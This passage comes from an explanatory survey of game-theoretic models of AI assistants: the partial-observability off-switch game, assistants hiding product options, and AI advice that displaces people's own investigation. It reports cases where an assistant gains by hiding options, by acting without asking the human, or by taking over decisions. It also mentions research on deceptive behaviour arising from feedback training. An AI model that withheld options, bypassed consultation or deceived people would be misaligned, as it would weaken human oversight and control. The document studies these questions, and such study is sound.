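| Never errs | 2 | 1.33 | **1.35** | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.21 |
| Never errs | 5 | 1.33 | 1.38 | **1.42** | **1.42** | 1.33 |

The simulations follow the same pattern. At $\beta = 0.01$, the assistant does best by hiding four products, effectively making the choice itself, even though it knows less than the human. As the human becomes more reliable, hiding products wastes more of what she knows, so the assistant should hide fewer. The assistant has reason to hide more products when it has more private information, and should hide none if it has no private information.

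With a reliable human, an assistant that knows all five second attributes raises the average only modestly, from 1.33 to 1.42, and it could do better by telling her what it knows. The gain is larger, from 1.00 to 1.21, with a human who chooses almost at random. An assistant that underestimated people's competence would therefore take over decisions it ought to leave to them.

### Better-informed people can receive less deference

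*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) shows that an assistant doesn't always consult people more when they know more. In this version of the game, the human is perfectly rational and shares the assistant's goal, but each may know something that the other doesn't.

In one example, an assistant has written code to delete files. The code is equally likely to be type A or type B, and only the assistant knows which. The human's operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

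| Operating system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the human knows only the first digit of the version number. The assistant does best by asking her every time. She approves if she has version 2 and refuses otherwise, which gives an average of 1. Running type A without asking would average only 5/6.

Now suppose she knows the full version number, so her old information is a garbling of her new information. If the assistant still asks every time, she approves for 1.1 and 2.0, and the average rises to 7/6. They do better still if the assistant runs type A without asking and asks only about type B. She then knows that any question concerns type B, so she refuses only if she has version 1.0. The average is then 4/3, and the assistant consults her half as often as before.

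She can now infer from being asked which type of code the assistant has. Garber and colleagues show that more information never lowers the payoff of the best pair of policies, as long as the extra noise in the less informed case doesn't secretly coordinate the two players. More information can make the assistant ask more or less often. Giving the assistant less information or a narrow channel for messages can also make it ask less. If it can send everything it knows, at least one optimal pair of policies has it always defer.

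Less deference counts as an improvement in this game because the payoff is what both players want. Garber and colleagues caution that a payoff function may not capture everything a person cares about, and someone might reasonably want to keep control even if it means a lower score. A designer therefore can't keep an assistant answerable to people just by giving them better information.

The payoff itself can fall if the human infers nothing from being asked. Garber and colleagues consider a person who decides based only on what she sees, as though the assistant had made no choice. For some such people, better information leads to worse results even when the assistant responds as well as it can. Ignoring the assistant's choice is simpler than working out what its questions imply, and probably more common. *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, a Berkeley doctoral thesis, uses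 a single framework for observation interference, the off-switch problem and the deceptive behaviour that training on human feedback can produce.

### Advice that replaces people's own effort

The players in these games have their knowledge from the start, but in practice people often have to work for it. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) study a person who receives AI advice, decides how much more to investigate, and then acts. In their model, investigating takes effort in proportion to how much uncertainty it removes, but they don't subtract that effort when they judge the quality of the final decision.

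In the main example, a patient has a mild condition (30%), a condition that makes treatment harmful (60%) or a severe condition (10%). Treatment is worth 1, −3 or 3 respectively, and no treatment is worth 0. The AI system identifies severe cases perfectly but does not distinguish between the other two conditions.

| | Quality of the decision | Cost of effort | Net value to the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
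| Without advice | 0.364 | 0.244 | 0.120 |
| With advice | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |

Without advice, the doctor investigates and finds some of the mild cases as well as severe ones. When she gets advice, she treats every severe case but no mild ones, because once she knows that a case isn't severe, finding out whether treatment would help is no longer worth the effort. The quality of her decisions falls by 17.6%, although she herself is better off because she saves that effort.

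More accurate advice can lower average quality before raising it. If the system gives the same advice with gradually increasing probability and otherwise stays silent, average quality falls steadily from 0.364 to 0.300. If it then replaces this advice with a full diagnosis more and more often, average quality rises from 0.300 to 0.600. Each step is an improvement in Blackwell's order, but stopping partway could leave average quality below where it started.

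Chen and colleagues prove that advice can't lower the quality of decisions in this model if the unknown has only two possible values. In that case, advice can change how much a person investigates, but it can't direct their attention to the wrong distinction. The guarantee doesn't hold for three or more values.

The unknown in the example is a fact about a patient, but a value learner could cause a similar problem by announcing its guess before asking what someone wants. A person who would otherwise have thought carefully may settle for the guess because it is just good enough. Their answer would then reveal less about their considered preference, even though the agent had only given them information. This extrapolates from the example and assumes that thinking about one's own preferences resembles other investigation that takes effort.

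Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, give some support to that comparison. They observe that someone who studies finance learns about investments in general while also recognising their own needs and forming preferences. In their model, this kind of effort produces knowledge of one's own situation and adds a little to the community's general knowledge. Personalised AI advice replaces the knowledge people would gain about their own situations, so they make less effort and contribute less to general knowledge.

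Each person gains from the advice at first, since nobody has to follow it and everyone can save effort. The harm falls on later users, who inherit less general knowledge. If effort responds strongly enough to advice and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore find that welfare is usually highest at an intermediate level of accuracy, whereas better pooling of what people learn always helps. They cite other researchers' evidence for the mechanism, including a fall in activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow as people turned to AI tools. This evidence fits the model but doesn't show that a collapse is likely.

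They propose adding noise to the advice so that people still have a reason to learn for themselves. Since the system could have given the more accurate advice just as easily, this looks like the kind of withholding that Emmons and colleagues define as interference. It would not break a rule against corrupting people's answers, because the noise affects only what the system tells them.
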